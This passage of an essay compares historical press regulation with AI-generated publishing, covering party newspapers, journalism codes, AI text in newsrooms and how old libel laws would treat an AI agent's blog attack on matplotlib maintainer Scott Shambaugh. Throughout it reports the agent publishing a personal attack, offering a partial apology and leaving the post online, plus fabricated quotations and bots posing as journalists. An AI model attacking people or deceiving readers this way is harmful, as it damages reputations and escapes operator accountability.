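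The closest comparison is between two corruption scandals fifty years apart. In September 1872 the *New York Sun*, once Benjamin Day's penny paper, published a letter suggesting that a congressman had placed shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company, with politicians who could help it. Nearly all of them were Republicans, like President Grant, who was running for re-election. Of eight pro-Grant papers that Gentzkow and colleagues read, four only alluded to the letter, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The pro-Grant papers used "lie" or a synonym about 1.6 times in the opening paragraphs of each article, compared with 0.3 times in papers opposed to Grant.

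In 1922 the story was Teapot Dome, in which the interior secretary leased naval oil reserves to businessmen who had given or lent him money. This time the news columns contained almost no abuse. But Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks, and three others reported only one of the eight main facts. Party papers had become more polite, but they were not much more willing to print bad news about their own side. Readers were better informed mainly because they could now buy an independent paper as well.

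Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a simple model. Suppose a real story attracts *C* extra buyers, and each copy brings in *a* from advertisers and costs *c* to print. Printing the story then earns *C*(*a* − *c*). An owner suppresses it if his party, or his own politics, makes silence worth more than that. If a scandal would sell 5,000 extra copies at a profit of half a cent each, a $50 favour from a politician is enough to suppress it. If it would sell 40,000 extra copies at a profit of a cent each, the favour has to exceed $400. Bigger cities, cheaper paper and more advertising all increase the profit an owner gives up by suppressing a story.

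Paper prices, circulation, advertising and city size all changed in ways that favoured independent newspapers. Papermakers switched from rags to wood pulp after 1867, and the real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. National daily circulation grew from 2.6 million to 33 million between 1870 and 1920. Advertising rose from half of newspaper income in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910. When a city's population doubled, the independents' share of its circulation rose by six or seven percentage points. At that rate, city growth accounts for about a third of the total rise in their share since 1870.

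Gentzkow and colleagues concede that they can't separate these causes, which all moved together. The economic account also fits the long run better than any particular decade. In the table, the independents' share of circulation fell between 1880 and 1900, while paper was getting cheaper and sales were growing fast. On the strict definition, their share was lower in 1920 than in 1880. Much of the later growth came from party papers that added "independent" to their label or, in the 1910s, switched to it.

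Papers with larger circulations generally covered Crédit Mobilier better, but Bennett's *New York Herald* was an exception, with an enormous readership and remarkably uninformative coverage. The model also assumes that newspapers can suppress stories but not invent them, so it can't explain the Moon Hoax.

Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, comes closer to showing cause and effect. She found that places with higher advertising revenue were more likely to have independent papers. Prosperity could explain both, so she tested the link using local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected how much advertisers spent in newspapers, and the result held. This approach assumes that the rules affected a paper's politics only through advertising revenue, but a town whose reformers restricted billboards may also have had readers who disliked party papers.

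### What historians make of it, and what it cost

Dan Schiller's *Objectivity and the News* (1981) traces the ideal of impartial news to the penny press. Schiller argues that its early readers, many of them artisans and tradesmen, thought the courts and the six-cent papers served the rich. Plain reports of police cases appealed to them as a promise of equal treatment. This helps explain why an editor would want to seem impartial, but Bennett's changes of mind about who killed Helen Jewett show that the promise did little to constrain him.

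Michael Schudson, in *Discovering the News* (1978), dates objectivity as a professional ideal to the years after the First World War. Reporters had seen governments and press agents manufacture news, and no longer trusted that honest people would simply report the facts. They adopted rules instead, such as attributing claims to a source and keeping opinion out of news stories. His account fits the polite coverage of Teapot Dome, but the economic argument better explains why owners let reporters work this way.

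Improvement came with fewer newspapers and higher startup costs. The number of big-city dailies in the sample fell from 486 in 1900 to 421 in 1920, although the cities were growing. Bennett had started the *Herald* in 1835 with about $500, but by the 1890s a modern press alone cost $40,000 to $80,000. More than half of these cities still had at least three dailies in 1920, and the one-paper town became common later.

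Losing a newspaper seems to affect politics. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009), in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, studied American dailies from 1869 to 2004 and found that one additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. In their later published version, most of the effect came from the first paper in a town. On that evidence, replacing three party papers with one good independent paper would lower turnout only a little, and losing the last paper would lower it more.

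### Schools, codes and press councils

The University of Missouri opened the first American journalism school in 1908, and Columbia followed in 1912 with money from the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer. Kansas editors adopted a code of ethics in 1910, and the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted its Canons of Journalism in 1923. The schools and codes probably did not start the change, because "slander" was already in decline by the 1880s, and they mostly wrote down what the better papers had begun to do.

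The Canons were soon tested. Harry Sinclair, the oilman who held the Teapot Dome lease, had paid $250,000 to settle a claim in which the owners of the *Denver Post* held a share, and the *Post* then dropped its attacks on the lease. The society's members argued for years about expelling Frederick Bonfils, one of the owners. He eventually left without being expelled, and the members decided that compliance with the Canons was voluntary.

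Press councils, which hear complaints from the public, have had mixed results. Sweden's dates from 1916, and a newspaper that loses a case there has to print the ruling and pay a fee. The American National News Council lasted from 1973 to 1984, and the *New York Times* refused to cooperate with it. In 2009 Britain's Press Complaints Commission reported finding no new evidence that phone hacking at the *News of the World* went beyond the two men already convicted. It withdrew the report in 2011, when the scale of the hacking became clear. A council that depends on newspapers for money and information can settle a complaint about a headline, but it is poorly placed to uncover what its members want to hide.

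Journalism codes have still had some effect. An editor can discipline a reporter for breaking a written rule, and a reader can cite the rule in a complaint to the editor.

### AI text in newspapers

Few American newspapers offer readers such a rule on AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 online articles published by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of AI and human writing. The combined share was 9.3 per cent at papers with circulations below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the combined share was 4.6 per cent for opinion pieces, often by guest writers, and 0.7 per cent for news.

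They then checked one flagged article from each of 200 newspapers. Only seven articles disclosed any AI use, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. Legal requirements to label AI text have so far done little to change this in the United States.

They also read 200 articles and found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the 100 labelled as AI and 5 of the 100 labelled as human. Newsroom staffing probably explains part of the gap, since the small papers that use AI most may also have the fewest people to check a story.

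Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but the main figure would change little even if the detector made many mistakes. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, it would have flagged fewer than 200 of the articles from 2025 if people had written them all, but it flagged 17,059. In a test on 1,000 articles, labels from a rival detector, GPTZero, matched 98.4 per cent of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4 per cent of its AI labels. If GPTZero were right every time, and the same rates held for every article, the total would drop only from 9.1 to about 8.6 per cent.

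An AI-text detector that is accurate enough for a survey can still be unfair to individuals, because even one false alarm in a thousand can damage someone's reputation. It can also give an accurate article the same label as an invented one.

Newsrooms have gone further since that survey. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that one person was publishing more than 50 stories a day on the business news site, which allows less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*, reports that a journalist accused Cleveland.com of running an AI article under her name while she was on her honeymoon. If she is right, a byline no longer shows that the named person even knew about the article.

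"Dr." Aria Bloom is a byline that doesn't belong to a real person. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a November article by Alberto Puliafito in The Fix, which calls Bloom a "fictional reporter". Bloom's title has since changed from "Dr." to "AI Research Agent". The new title is more honest, but readers still don't know who would correct a mistake.

### A correction in public

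Ars Technica had both a written rule and a named editor when it got the matplotlib story wrong. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about the AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, with quotations attributed to his blog. One was a prediction, which he never wrote, that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" would become harder to trace. Shambaugh added a note to his blog saying that he hadn't spoken to Ars Technica and that the quotations weren't his.

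404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that the site took the article down later that Friday, but TheWrap reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* that it did so two days later. That Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a note calling the quotations "a serious failure of our standards". He said that a check of recent work had found no other cases, and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh.

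Benj Edwards, one of the article's two named reporters, publicly took the blame. He said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog instead of its words. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* later confirmed that Ars Technica had dismissed him.

The correction was quick by newspaper standards, and someone lost his job. But it was incomplete. The article's link led to an error page when 404 Media tried it, so readers couldn't go back and find out which sentences were false. Leaving the article up with the false quotations marked would have served them better.

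Nobody at Ars Technica caught the error before publication, and the man it had misquoted exposed it. The same thing happened in Europe a few weeks later, when a journalist apologised for AI-fabricated quotations. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) explains that a Dutch freelancer had noticed suspicious passages and contacted the people quoted. Its reputation gave Ars Technica a strong reason to admit the mistake once somebody pointed it out, but didn't make anyone check the quotations first.

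### What is a free name worth?

Fisher had to apologise because Ars Technica would keep publishing under the same name. An agent's operator can delete the account and open another. Suppose a trusted name earns its owner *v* a month, a new one costs *F* to set up, and readers ignore newcomers for *n* months. A lie that ruins the name then costs the owner *F* + *nv*. For a sixteenth-century printer, *F* included a press and type that cost years of wages. For an agent's operator, *F* is close to zero, so the only deterrent to lying is the wait of *n* months, which depends on how wary readers are.

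In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed communities where anyone can take a new name for free, and concluded that such communities can do little better than distrust all newcomers, at the expense of the honest ones. Resnick later helped to measure this distrust on eBay, where an established dealer sold matched batches of old postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more under the usual name, which had a long record.

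Many readers of MJ Rathbun's blog were much less cautious, and believed an author whose name they had never seen before. Waiting for an author to build a long record helps only if readers measure that record in time or money rather than number of posts, because an agent can produce a year's worth of posts in an afternoon.

A publisher can also buy a name that readers already trust. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI text and invented writers. The company claims 50 million page views a month. After it bought Space Daily, it made up a NASA engineer to sign articles, according to *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026). The economist Steven Tadelis showed in 1999 why such deals can be profitable, as long as customers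 don't notice that the business has a new owner.

An agent can also keep its name while the model behind it changes, as MJ Rathbun did, so a good record from one month might be a poor guide to the next. Conversely, a publisher can change the name on existing articles. *Sports Illustrated* once published product reviews by invented authors, and when it replaced one, the old posts moved to the new name without any note, according to a report quoted by Poynter.

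A track record is more useful to readers if it belongs to the agent's operator, who stays the same when the agent's name or model changes. The operator doesn't have to be publicly named, because an editor who knows who runs an agent can vouch for it, as a bookseller once vouched for an anonymous novelist.

Some agents are already seeking that kind of backing. MATR's *AI Agents Trying to Be Real-Life Journalists* (2026) links to a *Wired* report on three, Jayden, Sam and Zack, that have been offering stories to editors. Others pose as reporters. A lawyer at an AI advocacy group received questions from a "Michael Chen" whose email struck him as odd. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that Chen didn't exist and that the site had published nearly 100 articles with real quotations gathered by fake writers.

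Vouching works only if the editor checks. Nuñez (2026), in *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, describes how Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at a Toronto magazine, became suspicious of one pitch and found that the freelancer had already placed fake stories with major newsrooms. Editors who hear about such cases will probably be slower to answer strangers, many of whom are young reporters trying to publish a first article.

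## Where does the comparison with print fail?

Lawmakers, printers and editors devised nearly all of these remedies for texts written by people. A self-publishing agent's texts have no human author, so some lessons from print may not apply to them. Several writers still think print is a good guide to AI.

Journalism professor Jeff Jarvis doesn't expect history to repeat itself. In his World Economic Forum interview, he says he studied print to help people decide what to keep from it and what to give up. He thinks print became ordinary around 1600, when readers had Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's novels and the first newspapers. That was 150 years after Gutenberg, so societies had several generations to adjust. Jarvis also doubts that anyone should try to control AI, because he thinks the danger lies in the people who use it. That fits someone who asks a chatbot for a smear better than it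 fits the matplotlib case, where the operator may only have been careless.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is keener on regulation. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), he compares the press to open-source software, since anyone could copy and improve Gutenberg's design. He thinks governments can't dictate how thousands of separate models behave, so they should regulate the effects of AI through audits and risk-based oversight. His precedent is Pope Leo X, who couldn't control the presses and in 1515 banned publishing books without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls the rule "ham-handed". It is also an odd example of regulating effects, because a censor reads a manuscript before it is published. Libel law fits his argument better because it deals with harm a publication has already done.

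Deni Ellis Béchard is more hopeful in Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, arguing that each cheap new medium has produced some good work along with a lot of rubbish. Samuel Johnson got his start in Grub Street, and by 1908 demand from about 8,000 five-cent cinemas was building a film industry. This pattern looks better in hindsight, because people remember Johnson and have forgotten most of the other Grub Street writers. It also relied on writers like Johnson learning from their hack work, and an operator who never reads an agent's posts learns nothing from them.

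### Which property is the comparison about?

These writers all invoke Gutenberg, but Jarvis is mostly interested in trust, Wheeler in a technology that spread beyond anyone's control, and Béchard in floods of cheap work. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object to this vagueness. They warn that governments will apply an old remedy to the wrong part of the new technology if they don't know which property of the press they are comparing.

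They ask where in human life a technology acts, what principle it works on, and what mechanism carries out that principle. A book's index and a language model both help people find information, so they act in the same place. But they work on different principles, because an index points to a page that the reader can check, while a model generates a probable answer from patterns in its training text. A card catalogue and a search engine work on the same principle through different mechanisms.

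They then distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on choices people could have made differently. They count identical copies as a structural consequence of printing, and the break-up of the Catholic Church as a contingent one, because it depended on translators and on princes who protected reformers. If a harm is structural, a label or a new interface rule won't remove it, so someone has to change the mechanism or keep an older system running beside it.

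The line is hard to draw, even in the example Qadri and colleagues use. Early printers corrected the type during a print run and bound the uncorrected sheets anyway, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ from one another. Qadri and colleagues concede that people can dispute the line, and they ask whether models are opaque by nature or because companies haven't published their training data or paid for enough research into how models work.

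They discuss search and encyclopedias, not agents that publish, but their test is still useful for agents, which differ from the printing press in at least five ways.

### Cheap words and an author nobody can punish

Print lowered the cost of copying texts, and language models also lower the cost of writing them. This is inherent in the technology, since a model that can write fluently for one person can do so for millions. It weakens any remedy that needs a person to deal with each text separately, such as licensing or the German right of correction. The right of correction suited a person whom one newspaper had wronged, but someone whom an agent attacks in fifty different posts would have to write fifty corrections. A tax on copies, like the newspaper stamp, also becomes less effective, because the agent may need only one copy of each text.

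Remedies that take the defender little effort per text become more valuable. Spam filters are the best example, and caps on how much each person may submit are another. Béchard notes that the makers of AI rubbish now spend almost nothing to produce it, while readers use up attention on it and come to doubt what they read. Filters and caps shift some of that burden back to the makers.

The second difference is that courts can't jail an agent and neighbours can't shun it. MJ Rathbun published an apology, left the attack online and carried on. A columnist who did the same would have lost some standing with readers and colleagues. Signed articles, professional codes and the severe punishment that Edward Coke wanted for anonymous libellers therefore have much less effect when the author isn't a person.

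Rules that apply to the person behind the agent become more important. The responsible editor is the closest precedent, since German law did not require him to have written anything. Court orders that don't depend on anyone's state of mind, like the one the Munich judges made against Google, also suit AI agents, which may not have states of mind.

Developers can also retrain the models that agents run on, a remedy that print never had. When William Cobbett lost his libel case in Philadelphia, the verdict could frighten other journalists but not change how they thought. A developer who trains a model to avoid personal attacks changes every agent that runs on the new version. Operators can keep using an old version, though, if it can be downloaded.

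### Many voices and machine readers

One person could always write under several names. In the 1710s Whig ministers secretly paid Daniel Defoe to work on Tory newspapers and soften their attacks. Defoe still had to write the articles himself, so his time limited how many voices he could keep up. An AI operator doesn't have that limit. Under one of Shambaugh's posts, a reader describes deleting a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots to insult her using her own personal information. Nobody has checked the story, but one person could easily run 300 accounts.

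One operator can run many agents, which makes limits on each account less effective. It also gives readers less reason to believe a story because several sources carry it, a habit that served newspaper readers well. Rules about ownership become more useful. From 1912, American newspapers had to name their owners so that readers could see when one interest stood behind several titles, and websites could similarly show which accounts share an operator. The ability to run many agents is a structural difference from print, but whether those agents can pass for separate people depends on how websites hand out accounts.

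Readers may also be machines. Shambaugh worries that an employer's personnel office will ask ChatGPT about him, and that ChatGPT will find the agent's post and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. He thinks a person who found the post would at least ask him about it or look up the original dispute. Nobody has shown that this has happened to him, but a reporter's AI tool has already misrepresented his side of the story by inventing quotations.

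Many of the signs that helped readers of print are lost when people read a model's version of a source. A bookseller's name on the title page told a buyer something about the book. According to Qadri and colleagues, a model can repeat a claim from a scientific paper and a claim from a chat forum in the same prose, so the user can't tell them apart. They think letting a model look up sources only partly solves this, because the user still reads the model's version first. Labels and imprints are therefore less useful, and so is a correction printed in the same typeface as the original, unless the model passes it on.

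Machine readers could also help victims. A search tool can retrieve both an attack and the reply to it in a second. That would make corrections more effective than they were on paper, if the companies running such tools had to give corrections weight. Requiring those companies to fix a summary after a complaint would help victims more than a duty on the original publisher. It would also fit libel law, since a post that only machines have read has probably harmed nobody until one of them repeats it to a person.

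### Few strong models, and many that nobody can recall

A handful of companies supply the strongest AI models, fewer than the twenty master printers Parliament allowed in 1662. Controlling the means of publishing, which failed when London was full of secret presses, could therefore work better now. If those companies trained their models not to attack private individuals, the rule would cover far more text than the licenser Roger L'Estrange ever read. It would also apply before the text was written, making it more thorough than any Stuart licensing system. But a government that could dictate the rule could suppress criticism in the same way, and nobody would see what had been suppressed. The companies also have commercial interests, as the Stationers did.

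In 1662 a searcher could seize a press and officials could make it unusable, but nobody can collect every copy of a model that people can download. Shambaugh points out that no central body can shut down agents like MJ Rathbun, because they run on a mixture of commercial and open models, using free software that is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Wheeler cites an estimate that GitHub hosted more than 8,000 open-source generative models in 2024.

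This difference from print depends on the choice to release a model, but nobody can undo a release. Recalls and bans are therefore weak remedies, especially for libel, because an agent doesn't need the strongest model to write a nasty blog post. This strengthens the case for holding the operator liable, since the operator is the only party who is always present, whichever model the agent uses.

### Printers took much of the punishment anyway

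A defender of the comparison can reply that governments also had trouble reaching the authors of printed work, and went after printers and sellers instead, as they did over Junius's letters and the unstamped papers. On this view, the law can also manage with an AI author it can't jail.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that agents leave the law helpless, but it works less well as a guide to whom the law should put pressure on, because the old intermediaries knew more. Somebody had to set every word of a pamphlet in type by hand, so at least one person besides the author had seen the text before it reached the public. No one at GitHub needed to see the agent's post before it went up.

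Legislators chose to give hosts legal protection and could narrow it. Unlike a compositor, a host can't read everything before it is published, but it can act on a court order.

### One blog post under five laws

If the agent's attack on Shambaugh had appeared in a small weekly paper, the operator would have been the paper's owner, GitHub its printer, and the agent its writer.

Under the 1662 *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* (full text on British History Online), GitHub would have needed a licence to publish the post about Shambaugh. The Act assigned any subject without its own licenser to the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London. Their deputy would have had to certify that the post contained nothing contrary to "good life or good manners", and it might well have failed that test. The Act also banned texts that scandalised any "particular person". For printing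 without a licence, GitHub would have lost the right to work as a printer for three years, and permanently after a second offence. The operator might have escaped punishment, because the main penalties covered only people in the printing trades. Shambaugh would have received no money under the Act, though he could have sued separately for libel.

The British law of 1798, *An Act for preventing the Mischiefs arising from the printing and publishing* newspapers anonymously, would have done more to help Shambaugh find the operator. The operator would have had to register as the owner or face a £100 penalty, and registering under a false name counted as perjury. If that failed, Shambaugh could have asked a court to make GitHub name the people behind the paper, and GitHub could not have objected. He would not have had to prove any part of his libel claim first, as he might today. The same clause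 would have helped a powerful man unmask an honest critic, although nobody could use the answers in any other case, and truth was a complete defence to a civil libel suit.

Under the German press law of 1874, the operator would have been the paper's responsible editor. The German term, *verantwortlicher Redakteur*, means only that he was answerable for the article, although the English translation, "commissioning editor", suggests that he had ordered it (German History in Documents and Images, *Reichsgesetz über die Presse*). So the operator couldn't have escaped punishment by showing that nobody had asked for the attack. German criminal law also punished insults, and even the line about a "little fiefdom" might have counted as one. GitHub could have avoided punishment by naming an operator who was in Germany.

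Shambaugh could also have made the paper print his correction. If the paper had named no editor, the police could have seized it without waiting for a judge, though a court had to confirm the seizure within days. But prosecutors had only six months to act. The agent published its post on 11 February 2026, so the deadline would have passed that August, with the operator still anonymous.

Under the Libel Act of 1843, Shambaugh could have sued the operator for damages without proving a financial loss. The Act's defence for newspapers required, among other things, a prompt and full apology. A half-apology after six days, with the attack still online, would hardly have qualified. In criminal trials, careful owners had a plea that covered the act of "any other Person". An agent isn't a person, so a judge might have treated the operator as the publisher without considering whether the operator had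 been careful. Prosecuting would have been risky for Shambaugh, because a private prosecutor who lost had to pay the other side's costs.

In California today, the operator could not plead that the agent had acted autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) shows that the sponsor was thinking of chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves, but Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* contains no exception for libel. The operator could still use the arguments about opinion and foreseeability.

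Shambaugh might also have to prove a financial loss. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* waives this requirement only if the words are defamatory without further explanation. Digital Media Law Project's *California Defamation Law* gives an accusation of crime as an example, and calling someone insecure is much milder. For punitive damages, Justia's *CACI No. 1704. Defamation per se* (2003), a model jury instruction, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is hard to prove against an operator who read nothing.

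| Law | Who would have answered | What they could plead | What Shambaugh could have got |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1662 | GitHub, as printer | That a licenser had approved the text | Nothing under the Act |
| Britain, 1798 | The operator as owner, and GitHub as printer | Truth, or having already left the paper | The operator's name, then damages if he won |
| Germany, 1874 | The operator as responsible editor, then GitHub | Special circumstances; for GitHub, proper care or naming the operator | A free correction within days, and a prosecution if begun within six months |
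| Britain, 1843 | The operator | Truth, or an apology with payment if there was no gross negligence | Damages without proof of loss |
| California, 2026 | The operator | Opinion, truth, or that nobody could have foreseen it | Damages for false statements of fact, if he could find the operator |

The table makes the older laws look broader than they were, because most covered only printed matter and none would have applied to a blog without some stretching. The 1798 Act applied only to newspapers and similar papers, and a diary of software repairs might not have counted even on paper. The German definition was the broadest, covering anything copied by "mechanical or chemical means" for distribution. Only the criminal sections of the 1843 Act, which punished anyone who published a defamatory libel, did not mention print.

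Under California's *Civil Code section 48a* (Public.Law), a person who sues a daily or weekly news publication must first demand a correction, within 20 days of learning about the article, or recover only specific financial losses. This gives newspapers a reason to correct mistakes. The agent's blog probably isn't a news publication, so Shambaugh could have sued without asking for a correction, and the operator would have had less reason to publish one.
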